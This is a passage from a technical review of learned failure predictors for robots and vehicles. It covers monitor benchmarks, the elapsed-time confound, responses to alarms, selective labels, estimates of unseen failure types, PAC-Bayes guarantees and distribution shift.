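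| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average lead (share of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE-LSTM | 16% | 11% | +10.0% |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | +4.5% |
| π₀ | SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | −1.9% |
| π₀ | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | +12.0% |

Diff-DAgger has the longest lead because it raises an alarm in almost every run. If a run fails after an early chance alarm, it counts as a caught failure with a long lead. Some of ReAP's lead on OpenVLA may also come from chance alarms, since it raised an alarm in 27 per cent of the successful runs. SAFE-LSTM's lead looks good only because the average leaves out the 84 per cent of failures that it missed. On π₀, ReAP missed some failures but had fewer false alarms and a small lead, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

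Using two thresholds also makes false alarms more likely. If each threshold allows false alarms in 15 per cent of successful runs, the two together can produce them in up to 30 per cent. In one of the OpenVLA tests, the prediction network caught 17 failures that the detector missed and added 7 false alarms.

ActProbe works without camera images or internal activations. Policies such as π₀ plan a chunk of several actions and carry out only some of them before planning again, so successive chunks overlap. One of ActProbe's two main inputs is the mean squared difference between the two plans for the overlapping steps, which grows when the policy keeps revising its plan. Kuhn's trajectory predictor used the same kind of evidence in cars. The other is the overall size of the planned actions, since large corrections often come before a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines these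 inputs with a description of the task and the time elapsed.

Huang and colleagues measured how well the highest score in the first quarter of each run separated failures from successes. ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.758 over nine tests, 0.046 above the best competing method. They also recorded how far into the run the alarm came, but this is not a lead time because it doesn't depend on when the trouble began. In a trial with a humanoid robot, using a threshold set entirely in simulation for a 15 per cent false-alarm rate, ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 attempts, 6 of 12 with a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton. The best competing method was right in 5 of 24, 2 with the pear and 3 with the carton.

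Computing time reduces an alarm's lead. Hide-and-Seek took about a millisecond per step, and ReAP's prediction network added about 14 milliseconds to each policy call. Park and colleagues also tried asking a vision-language model at every step whether the robot was failing, but each answer took 2.3 seconds, which would use up a short lead.

### The elapsed-time trap

In simulated tests, a successful run ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed run usually continues until the time limit. An alarm based only on elapsed time can therefore appear to predict failure. Suppose the limit is 300 steps and nine out of ten successful runs finish within 180. An alarm that goes off at step 180 in every unfinished run would catch every failure that continues to the limit and give false alarms in 10 per cent of successes.

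In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a study of monitors that keep learning after deployment, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found this effect in LIBERO-Spatial, another set of simulated tasks. Elapsed time alone flagged every failure at a false-alarm rate of 0.101. They then compared scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded run of each task. This gave every run the same elapsed-time score, so the AUROC for elapsed time fell to 0.500.

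A run that has lasted longer than almost every successful run has probably failed, and a time limit is a simple way to stop it. But a time limit triggers only after most successful runs would have finished, so it can't prevent earlier failures, such as dropping a cup.

Common accuracy measures do little to expose the problem. In the 300-step example, the clock's balanced accuracy is 0.95, higher than Hide-and-Seek's 0.852 for OpenVLA on familiar tasks. Park and colleagues also report time-weighted accuracy, which gives a caught failure less credit the later the alarm comes. The clock's alarm comes 60 per cent of the way through each failed run, so it scores (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65, compared with 0.660 for Hide-and-Seek. Run lengths on LIBERO-10 differ from those in the example, so the similar scores aren't evidence that Hide-and-Seek works like a clock. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to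 the marked start of trouble on average, but an alarm at a fixed time could do the same. A better test would be whether the alarm comes earlier in runs where trouble starts earlier.

Longer runs tend to have higher peak scores even when the score contains no information about time. If a predictor outputs random numbers, a failed run with 300 scores will have a higher peak than a successful run with 150 about two times out of three, because it has more chances. Comparing peaks over whole runs would give these random numbers an AUROC of about 0.67.

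ActProbe's results are hard to interpret for this reason. Elapsed time is one of its inputs, and its AUROC for OpenVLA on familiar tasks rose from about 0.77 in the first quarter of the run to 0.98 over the whole run. A score based only on elapsed time would improve in the same way, although many failures do become more obvious with time. If the first quarter means a quarter of each run's own length, failed runs also contribute more steps to the early comparison. A competing method that measures only disagreement between successive plans scored between 0.62 and 0.78 in the seven first-quarter tests where it applied. This suggests the planned actions carry some information, although the extra steps could have helped that method too.

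The rising labels that Liu and colleagues use could also lead a network to track elapsed time, because late steps with high labels occur only in failed runs. Their preferred thresholds depend on the fraction of the run completed, too. A robot doesn't know in advance how long a run will last, so a live system has to use something like the time limit in place of the actual length.

Jadhav and colleagues correct for run length by comparing runs over equal durations, but this ignores any sign of failure that appears after the shortest successful run has ended, so a predictor that detects late mistakes well could get a poor score. They also compare failures and successes only within the same task, because a predictor could otherwise score well just by recognising the harder tasks. On real robots, run length can bias the comparison in the other direction, because some failed runs end early.

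## What a robot or vehicle does with the warning

An early alarm helps only if the machine has a useful response. The machine can stop or carry out a fallback manoeuvre, call a human, plan a route around places where failure is likely, or choose the action with the lowest predicted risk. Stopping or calling a human requires only a risk score for the present moment. Route planning needs a score for each place on the map, and choosing between actions needs one for each candidate action.

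### Stopping and falling back

Daftry and colleagues' drone falls back on emergency manoeuvres, while a driverless car usually makes a safe stop. According to *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), the engineering standard J3016 requires a driverless vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically a stable stop, before its automation disengages.

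A robot arm can abandon the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what would have happened without the alarm, which an ordinary trial can't show. To find out, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every eight or ten steps, then restored each state and let the robot continue in different ways. They ran 128,340 of these continuations with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅.

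In one version the policy carried on, with small random disturbances to its movements. In the other, a script made the arm freeze, put down whatever it was holding and draw back before the policy resumed. The researchers counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%. Of 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT on a set of altered tasks, 14 had a recoverable moment when the policy carried on, and 34 had one when the script was also available. In the other 32, a better-timed alarm would have helped little without a better response. Under some other conditions the script made success less likely.

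Stopping and resetting is always possible in these tests, but it takes time. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts. A failed attempt lasts 220 steps, a successful one lasts 100, and a reset takes the same time as 1,000 steps. A detector that stopped every failure at the first step would save about 2,200 steps. A false alarm halfway through an attempt that would have succeeded adds about 1,200 steps, because the robot must reset and try again. The detector therefore saves time overall only if it raises fewer than two false alarms in the 90 successful attempts, a rate of about 2 per cent. If the robot failed in only 1 attempt in 100, the limit would be about 0.2 per cent.

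Using the failure rates and run lengths from their own tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put the limit for such a perfect detector at 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Real monitors did worse. One raised an alarm when the arm had not moved noticeably for some time, with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms. Acting on its alarms led to about one more reset for every twelve completed tasks than having no monitor. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests based on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on their alarms was not better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

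These losses include only time and resets. If an early stop also prevented a broken glass or an injury, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

### Calling a human

ThriftyDAgger, a method described in *Physical AI*, calls a person when several versions of the policy disagree, which it treats as a sign of a novel state, or when a learned estimate of the chance of failure is high. In one experiment, ten participants played a memory card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Both the robots and the people did better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods, and the people intervened less.

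Robotaxis also call for help. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, then a robotaxi operator, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) quotes a spokesperson giving the rate in its title. Teslarati reported that the chief executive also said cars often sent a request before they were certain of needing help, and resolved many of these before a person looked. Cruise thus accepted many unnecessary requests so that its cars would ask early, and such requests do little harm as long as someone is free to answer.

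Remote staff can fall behind when many cars meet the same problem at once. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe before they go. By about 5 p.m. requests were far above normal and answers came late, so some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m. its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all of them involved dark lights.

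Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each handles one request at a time, they can help about 2 per cent of the fleet at any moment. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send requests less often.

Neither company's account mentions a model trained on the car's past errors. No robotaxi operator seems to have published results from using such a model in service, and Kuhn's results for BMW come from recorded test drives.

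### Planning a route around likely failures

A robot that can estimate its chance of failing in each corridor can choose another route before an alarm is needed. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that does this for a wheeled robot with two cameras.

The planner uses a map of locations joined by stretches of path. Each stretch has an expected travel time and a probability of failure. Some failures are catastrophic, such as a collision that ends the task. Others need outside help, such as when the robot gets stuck because it detects an obstacle that isn't there. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected total time, including recovery. If a 60-second route has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to fix, its expected time is 60 + 30 = 90 seconds. An 80-second route with a 1 per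 cent chance of the same failure has an expected time of 83 seconds, so the robot chooses the longer route.

To estimate these probabilities, Rabiee and colleagues split the prediction into two parts:

*P*(failure | image) = ∫ *P*(failure | φ) *P*(φ | image) dφ,

where φ stands for image features linked to perception errors. For the perception part they trained a network much like the one in *IVOA* to mark image patches where the estimated distance is probably wrong. It needs no crashes for its labels, and it learns what a misleading surface looks like, regardless of location.

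The task part estimates which perception errors will make the robot fail. A wrong distance to a far wall may not matter, but a wrong distance to a glass door ahead does. Its training labels come from human interventions, and image patches recorded shortly before a failure count as linked to it. One network takes all the suspicious patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blank, and another takes each patch alone. The system predicts a failure only when both networks do.

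Rabiee and colleagues describe the task part as learning during deployment. In their experiments, however, both parts trained on logs from a separate environment. What the robot learned on site was the failure probability of each stretch, which it updated by Bayes' rule. Let *o*₀ be the odds of failure assumed at the start, *o*ₜ the odds after *t* observations, and *q*ₜ the failure probability that the networks give for observation *t*. Then

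*o*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ × (*q*ₜ / (1 − *q*ₜ)) / *o*₀.

If the starting probability is 1 per cent, *o*₀ is 1/99. An observation with *q* = 0.7 raises the odds to 7/3, or a probability of 70 per cent. A second observation with the same *q* raises the probability to 99.8 per cent. The formula treats the two observations as independent, so its estimate will be too high if both show the same shiny floor from the same angle. When the robot actually fails on a stretch, a fixed probability replaces *q*.

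The researchers compared this planner with one that counts past failures on each stretch, and so can avoid a stretch only after failing there. They tested both in environments that were not used for training.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, with prediction | Completed, counting failures | Failures avoided, with prediction | Failures avoided, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
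| Real robot, 60 m² maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The three real-robot tests are small, but their results agree. In simulation, the predicting planner took as long per task on average as a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, counting only tasks that both competing planners completed.

The predictor was less impressive than the planner. When the simulated car drove every stretch 50 times, the predictor correctly predicted failures a little over 70 per cent of the time. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data. The planner can still do well, probably because when the predictor misses a cause, the robot fails once and then avoids that stretch.

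Splitting the prediction into two parts helped in a new environment. Rabiee and colleagues trained a single network on the same simulated data to predict failures directly from the camera images. It matched the two-part system in the training environment but did much worse in the new one.

### Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk

In *LaND*, the failure predictor replaces the controller. A small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control and took over when it was about to hit something, enter the street or turn into a driveway. In six hours the robot covered 17.4 kilometres and recorded 34,800 data points, with 1,926 of these disengagements, or about one every nine metres.

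The trained network takes the current camera image and scores each step of a planned series of steering commands. Training on sequences of equal length lets it score full-length plans even when trouble is close. The robot then looks for the series with the lowest cost,

*C* = Σₕ ( *d̂*ₜ₊ₕ + α‖*a*ₜ₊ₕ − *g*‖² ),

where *d̂* is the predicted chance of a disengagement, *a* the steering command and *g* the desired direction. The weight α sets how much the direction matters. The pavements in the tests had no junctions, so α was zero and the robot only minimised risk. If the predicted chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for going straight and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for bearing left, the costs are 1.2 and 0.4, and the robot bears left. It searches with 8,192 sampled series, carries out the first command of the best plan, and then plans again.

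On 2.3 kilometres of pavement that was not in its training data, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. A network trained on the same data to imitate good driving averaged 13.4 metres, and an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0. The researchers could not reproduce the competing methods exactly, which may account for part of the gap. In another test, extra training on data from a 1.3-kilometre route raised the robot's average on that route from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, though some of the gain may come from familiarity with the route.

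Minimising predicted risk works here partly because the robot can only choose its heading. If it could also choose its speed, it would often minimise predicted risk by standing still. A search over thousands of plans also tends to select plans whose risk the network underestimates.

### A learned predictor in a working fleet

Amazon has published results from a working fleet that uses this approach. Its Robin robots lift parcels from a conveyor belt with eight suction cups. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained a model on about 395,000 past picks to estimate the chance that a candidate pick will succeed, based on features such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of cups that would touch it. The robot ranks the candidates by this estimate and carries out the highest-ranked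 pick it can reach without a collision. The model is in effect a failure predictor, but its predictions are used to choose between picks rather than to raise alarms.

The system handled more than 200 million parcels during the evaluation. In a comparison with about 1.16 million picks for each method, 6.3 per cent of picks failed when the model ranked the parcels and 7.7 per cent failed under hand-written rules. A follow-up, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), reports that the fleet had handled over 2 billion parcels in total, some of them using earlier methods.

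Later, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, used the predictor to improve the candidate picks. They shifted and rotated picks at random, recorded which changes raised the predicted chance of success, and trained a second model to suggest such changes. Missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent over a million picks per group, in test cells that resemble the warehouses. Picks that lifted two or more parcels at once rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 per cent. The predictor had trained only on missed picks, so its score did not penalize lifting several parcels.

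### The evidence lost by acting on alarms

Once a system stops or hands over control, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Suppose a controller would fail in 100 of 1,000 situations. The predictor raises an alarm in 80 of these and in 90 of the other 900, so its miss rate is 20 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. If the machine stops at every alarm, its log contains 20 failures, 810 successes and 170 stops with no outcome. The error rates that engineers calculate from this log depend on how many of the 170 stops they assume would have been failures.

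| Treatment of the 170 stops | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0% | 100% |
| Count each as a prevented failure | 0% | 10.5% |
| Count each as a needless stop | 17.3% | 100% |
| Let one alarm in ten pass, chosen at random | about 10% | about 20% |
| True values | 10% | 20% |

If the machine ignores 17 of the 170 alarms, about 8 failures and 9 successes will follow. Each outcome represents ten similar cases, so engineers can estimate that about 80 of the alarms were justified and 90 were false. With only 17 outcomes, the estimated false-alarm rate will usually be between 6 and 14 per cent, and a longer trial would narrow this range. The machine must choose which alarms to ignore at random, because engineers would learn nothing about the strong alarms if it ignored only the weakest. Ignoring the alarms leads to about eight failures, so engineers need a setting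 where failing does little harm.

Retraining on the new log alone can also make the next predictor miss failures that the current one catches. The log contains the 20 failures that the current predictor missed and none of the 80 that it caught. If the current predictor caught most failures caused by glare, the next one will have few examples of them to learn from and may treat glare as safe. Engineers can keep the older data, but it goes out of date when they replace the controller it describes.

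Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses it for bail, where nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which outcomes doctors see. It evaluates the forecasts on observed outcomes where they exist and on expert guesses elsewhere. Waymo acknowledges a similar gap in its filing: without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always be certain that the car needed remote help to proceed.

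Route planning and action choice also limit the evidence a robot collects. If Rabiee and colleagues' planner wrongly marks a corridor as dangerous, the robot stops going there and collects no data that could correct the mistake. A robot that chooses between actions learns only the outcome of the one it takes.

Amazon's robots normally picked parcels up near the centre, and a model trained on those picks had an AUROC of 0.802 on picks at random points. When Li and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the training data with randomly placed picks, the AUROC rose to 0.848. On central picks it rose only from 0.755 to 0.758, so a test on the usual picks would have missed the improvement.

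When the model ranked the options, allowing picks anywhere on the parcel caused only about six more failures per thousand picks than keeping to the centre. Most failed picks probably need only a second attempt, although a person has to retrieve any parcel that falls off the belt.

A car can't safely ignore alarms on public roads, and if a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can ignore alarms on a closed track, or restore the same moment in a simulator and try both heeding the alarm and ignoring it, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did. But both methods reveal outcomes only for situations that someone has thought to build.

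## Why recorded failures say little about some new conditions

Engineers measure a failure predictor's miss rate on recorded failures, so the result depends on which kinds of failure were recorded. The miss rate can change a great deal in a new place, where the mix of failures may differ, even if the predictor stays the same.

### The miss rate as a sum over failure types

Let *q*ₖ be the share of failures that belong to type *k*, such as glare or blur, and let *m*ₖ be the share of those failures that raise no alarm. The overall miss rate is

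*M* = Σₖ *q*ₖ*m*ₖ.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office fails mostly because of glare and motion blur, and its predictor usually catches these failures. The robot also fails for many rare reasons, and the predictor usually misses those failures. The robot then moves to a hospital, where the causes that were rare in the office are more common.

| Failure type | Miss rate | Share of failures, office | Share of failures, hospital |
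|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Blur | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Rare reasons | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| All failures | | 27% missed | 54% missed |

The overall miss rate doubles, although the predictor is as good at each type as before. Another test on the office failures would still give 27 per cent.

Engineers who knew the hospital's mix could calculate the 54 per cent before the move. But a log provides no miss rate for a type it doesn't contain. If a share *u* of the failures in the new place are of unrecorded types, then

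*M* = (1 − *u*)*M*_known + *uM*_new,

where *M*_new could be anything from 0 to 1. With a miss rate of 20 per cent on known types and *u* at 15 per cent, the total lies between 17 and 32 per cent. With *u* at 60 per cent, it lies between 8 and 68 per cent. If the predictor's score carries no information about the new types, it catches them only by chance.

The miss rate within a type can change too. Glare from a low winter sun may look different from glare on a polished floor, so a predictor that catches one may miss the other. Engineers can divide glare into finer types, but each type then has fewer recorded failures.

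### Estimating the share of unrecorded types

Statisticians can estimate *u* as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a log holds 200 failures, 30 of which are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate is 30 divided by 200, so about 15 per cent of further failures should be of a new type. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the rule to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

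The rule works because any of the 200 failures could have been the last to arrive. A failure arriving last would have been new to the log only if no other failure shared its type. This is true of 30 of them, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 15%. The estimate is fairly rough with 200 failures. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for *n* observations, which here means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points.

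One example of a failure type may not be enough to train a predictor, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to conditions with too little data as well as those with none. If another 15 types appear exactly twice in the log, they account for 30 failures. Removing any one of these from the log would leave one example of its type. So about 15 per cent of further failures will belong to types with a single recorded example, and about 30 per cent to types with one or none.

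The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type of failure. Grouping all failures involving reflections into one type leaves fewer types with a single failure, which lowers the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. A similar test for a failure predictor would be to train it on the rest of the log and check whether it misses that failure.

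Li, Hays and colleagues also show how slowly the chance of seeing a new kind of failure can fall. They used a language model to help group the failures in recorded sessions of AI programs that write code into 538 categories. At the start, the next session had about a 15 per cent chance of containing a new kind of failure. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had dropped below 10 per cent.

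The Good-Turing rule assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. It uses only the counts in the log, so its estimate is 15 per cent whether the robot stays in the office or moves to a snowy car park. The true share in the car park could be 15 per cent or 90 per cent, and the office log provides no evidence about which. *STADS* (2018), which applies the rule to undiscovered errors in software, has a similar limit because its estimate covers only inputs that the testing program could generate. Li, Hays and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

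Their method can correct for a change in conditions if the size of the change is known. Suppose rain made up 10 per cent of the logged hours and will make up 30 per cent in future. Engineers can then count each rain failure three times and each dry one 0.78 times, since dry hours fall from 90 to 70 per cent. If 40 of the 200 failures happened in rain, including 10 of the 30 single ones, the estimate rises from 15 to about 19 per cent. This works only for conditions that appear in the log, so if none of the logged hours had snow, reweighting can't correct for it.

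Engineers may also worry about a kind of failure that has never happened, such as driving into floodwater. Suppose a fleet has driven 10,000 hours without one. This record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one in 3,300 hours, because at that rate the chance of no failures would be *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 3/*n* after *n* hours without an event. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would average three such failures a day.

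The rule of three also assumes that conditions stay the same. If only 200 of the 10,000 hours were in fog, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate in fog is one failure every 67 hours. If none were in snow, the rule gives no limit for snow.

### A guarantee for new cases from the same source

Some failure predictors come with a mathematical guarantee. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, used PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They trained a neural network on camera data from a robot whose controller they treated as a black box. The predictor makes an error if it misses a failure or raises a false alarm at any point in a run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments, its chance of error in a new environment is at most

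*Ĉ* + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)].

*Ĉ* is the average error in the *N* training environments. The theory covers a predictor chosen at random from many, so training adjusts a probability distribution *Q* over the network's weights. The engineers fix a second distribution, *P*, before they use those environments, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far training has moved *Q* from *P*. If the network memorises its training environments, *Q* usually ends up far from *P* and the guarantee is weaker. Farid and colleagues trained *P* on a separate set of environments so that *Q* would not have to move far.

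Suppose the training error is 10 per cent, the KL term is 10 and δ is 0.01. With 10,000 environments, the square-root term is 0.03, so the guaranteed maximum error is 13 per cent. With only 100 environments, the square-root term is 0.30 and the guaranteed maximum rises to 40 per cent.

Farid and colleagues tested predictors for a drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. They trained the predictors in simulation, then tried them on real hardware without interrupting the controller, so they could see whether each alarm was justified.

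| Test | Controller fails (simulation) | Guaranteed limit on predictor's error | Predictor's error (simulation) | Predictor's errors (real trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
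| Arm, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The guarantees are impressively close to the errors in simulation, but less impressive compared with the error of a predictor that never raises an alarm. For the best arm controller, that error would be 12.4 per cent, not much above the guaranteed 8.7 per cent.

In the real trials, the drone's predictors caught all 11 crashes, but a predictor that misses 24 per cent of crashes would do the same about one time in twenty. The middle arm controller's 4 errors in 30 trials are slightly above the guaranteed rate. Farid and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the small number of trials or to differences between simulated and real camera images. The guarantee strictly covers only simulated environments, so the hardware trials fall slightly outside it.

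Because a low total error can hide missed failures, Farid and colleagues also derive separate limits on misses and false alarms. These include an extra margin of

(5/3)√[(1 − *p*) ln(2/δ) / (*Np*)],

where *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of runs in the rarer group, usually the failures. With 10,000 runs and δ at 0.01, the margin is about 0.10 if *p* is 12.5 per cent. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the margin is 1.2, which is useless because no miss rate can exceed 1. About 1.5 million runs would be needed to bring it back to 0.10. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like statistical approaches in general, struggles when a controller succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

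Farid and colleagues also assume that the robot's future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The "novel" environments in their tests are new arrangements of obstacles or mugs produced by the same random procedure. Their theory shows that the predictor has not merely memorised particular arrangements, but its guarantee does not cover environments produced by a different procedure, which they leave to future work.

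### Two worlds with the same records

More data from the old conditions cannot remove this limit. Suppose a robot that has only driven on clear paths meets smooth patches of snow, and its obstacle detector reports free space. The snow might usually hide a kerb, making the detector usually wrong, or usually cover flat ground, making it usually right. The robot's log and its images of the snow could be identical in either case, so they cannot show which is true.

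As a simplified case, suppose two worlds produce the same log, but the detector is always wrong on snow images in the first and always right on them in the second. A predictor trained on the log is the same in both worlds, so it raises an alarm on the same share *a* of the snow images. Its miss rate on snow is then 1 − *a* in the first world, and its false-alarm rate on snow is *a* in the second. These rates add up to 1 whatever the training method, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. Raising an alarm on every snow image would be cautious, but in the second world the robot would stop unnecessarily every time.

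Engineers rarely think the two worlds are equally likely. They may know that the local paths have kerbs, or have data from another robot that works in snow. This information can justify a choice, but it does not come from the robot's log.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version for classifiers. Even if engineers know everything about the old conditions, including the right answers, and know exactly how often each input occurs in the new ones, they cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new conditions without assumptions that determine how the right answers there depend on the inputs.

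Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each answer for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the answers become more or less common but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. The same data can fit both assumptions, yet each can imply a different error rate.

Suppose a controller fails in 20 per cent of recorded cases, and its camera image is grainy in 80 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes. A failure predictor raises an alarm whenever the image is grainy. Later, the share of grainy images rises from 32 to 56 per cent. The robot may have moved to a darker building, where grainy images are more common but the controller is no more likely to fail on one than before (covariate shift). Or its camera cable may be wearing out, which makes the controller fail more often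 and usually makes the image grainy as well (label shift).

| Conditions | Alarms | Controller fails | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 32% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Darker building | 56% | 31% | 8% | 40% |
| Worn cable | 56% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The engineers see the same number of alarms in both new situations. Unless they find out which alarms were justified, or inspect the cable, they can't tell whether the controller fails in 31 or 60 per cent of cases.

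### When a new condition causes an old kind of failure

These arguments show that the log alone guarantees nothing about new conditions, but they don't show that predictors usually fail there. The two worlds could differ in any way, while real changes are often less strange. Fresh snow, for example, can hide the texture of the ground, and software that estimates distance by matching points between two images has trouble with any surface that lacks texture. A predictor that has learned from blank white walls that missing texture leads to errors may therefore give a useful warning the first time it sees snow. Fog, a dirty lens and a fast turn may also cause failures through a loss of detail that the predictor already recognises.

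Garg and colleagues describe a condition under which such transfer works. Let *h(x)* be a summary of the input *x*, such as the amount of texture in an image, that contains everything in *x* relevant to the right answer. If the relation between *h(x)* and the right answer stays the same, and every value of *h(x)* in the new conditions also occurred in the old ones, engineers can estimate the new error rate from old data. For failure prediction, the right answer is whether the controller fails.

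In the snow example, this means that snow must affect the controller only through lost texture. If snow also makes the wheels slip, a predictor of distance errors won't predict the resulting failures. A given loss of texture must also be as harmful on snow as on a wall. The log must contain surfaces as blank as snow, because a predictor trained only on slightly faded walls has to extrapolate to blanker surfaces.

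To warn of failures in snow, the predictor must also have learned to recognise lost texture itself. If all the blank walls in the log were in one corridor, it may have learned the corridor's lighting instead. It would then score just as well on held-out images from that building but give no warning in snow. The risk of learning the wrong cue may be why the two-part predictor of Rabiee and colleagues transferred better than a single network.

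Without any failures from the new conditions, engineers can measure the texture in new images to see whether it falls within the recorded range, or remove texture from old images to see whether the score rises. But they cannot use these checks to rule out an unknown second cause.

Garg and colleagues also give some evidence that changes are often mild enough for old data to be useful. Their method sets a threshold on a classifier's confidence so that the share of old inputs below it equals the classifier's old error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. For example, if a classifier was wrong 8 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of new inputs fall below the threshold, the estimate is 20 per cent. Across many image and language datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. However, the method estimates only the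 total number of errors, and a monitor also has to tell which cases are wrong. Garg and colleagues also point out that the method must fail under some changes.

Some new failures involve no damage to the image. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign. A car should go once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set will include people, poles and stop signs, and the image may be sharp, so a predictor that has learned about blur and glare would have no basis for raising an alarm. Koopman also reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

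### Failures that remain after repairs

Engineers use recorded failures both to train a predictor and to improve the controller. Suppose the office robot has 1,000 failures a year, 500 from glare, 300 from blur and 200 from rare causes, and the predictor catches 730 of them. Engineers then retrain the controller and eliminate 90 per cent of the glare and blur failures, which leaves 280 failures a year, 200 of them from rare causes. The old predictor catches 109 of the 280 and misses 171, so its miss rate has risen from 27 to 61 per cent.

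The robot is much safer, and even the number of missed failures has fallen from 270 to 171. But the predictor now helps less. It still raises alarms for the glare and blur that used to cause failures, and about 620 of these alarms a year are now false. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms in these situations are justified, even before counting the false alarms it raised from the start. Retraining the predictor on the new controller would remove many of the false alarms, but it would have few examples of each remaining cause to learn from.

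If a car fails once every 100 hours on average, its log will contain about 100 failures after 10,000 hours of driving. How much a repair achieves depends on how those failures are spread across types.

| | 10 types, each once in 1,000 hours | 500 types, each once in 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Types recorded | 10 | about 91 |
| Types recorded exactly once | 0 | about 82 |
| Good-Turing estimate of new types | 0% | 82% |
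| Failure rate after repairing every recorded type | almost zero | once in 122 hours |

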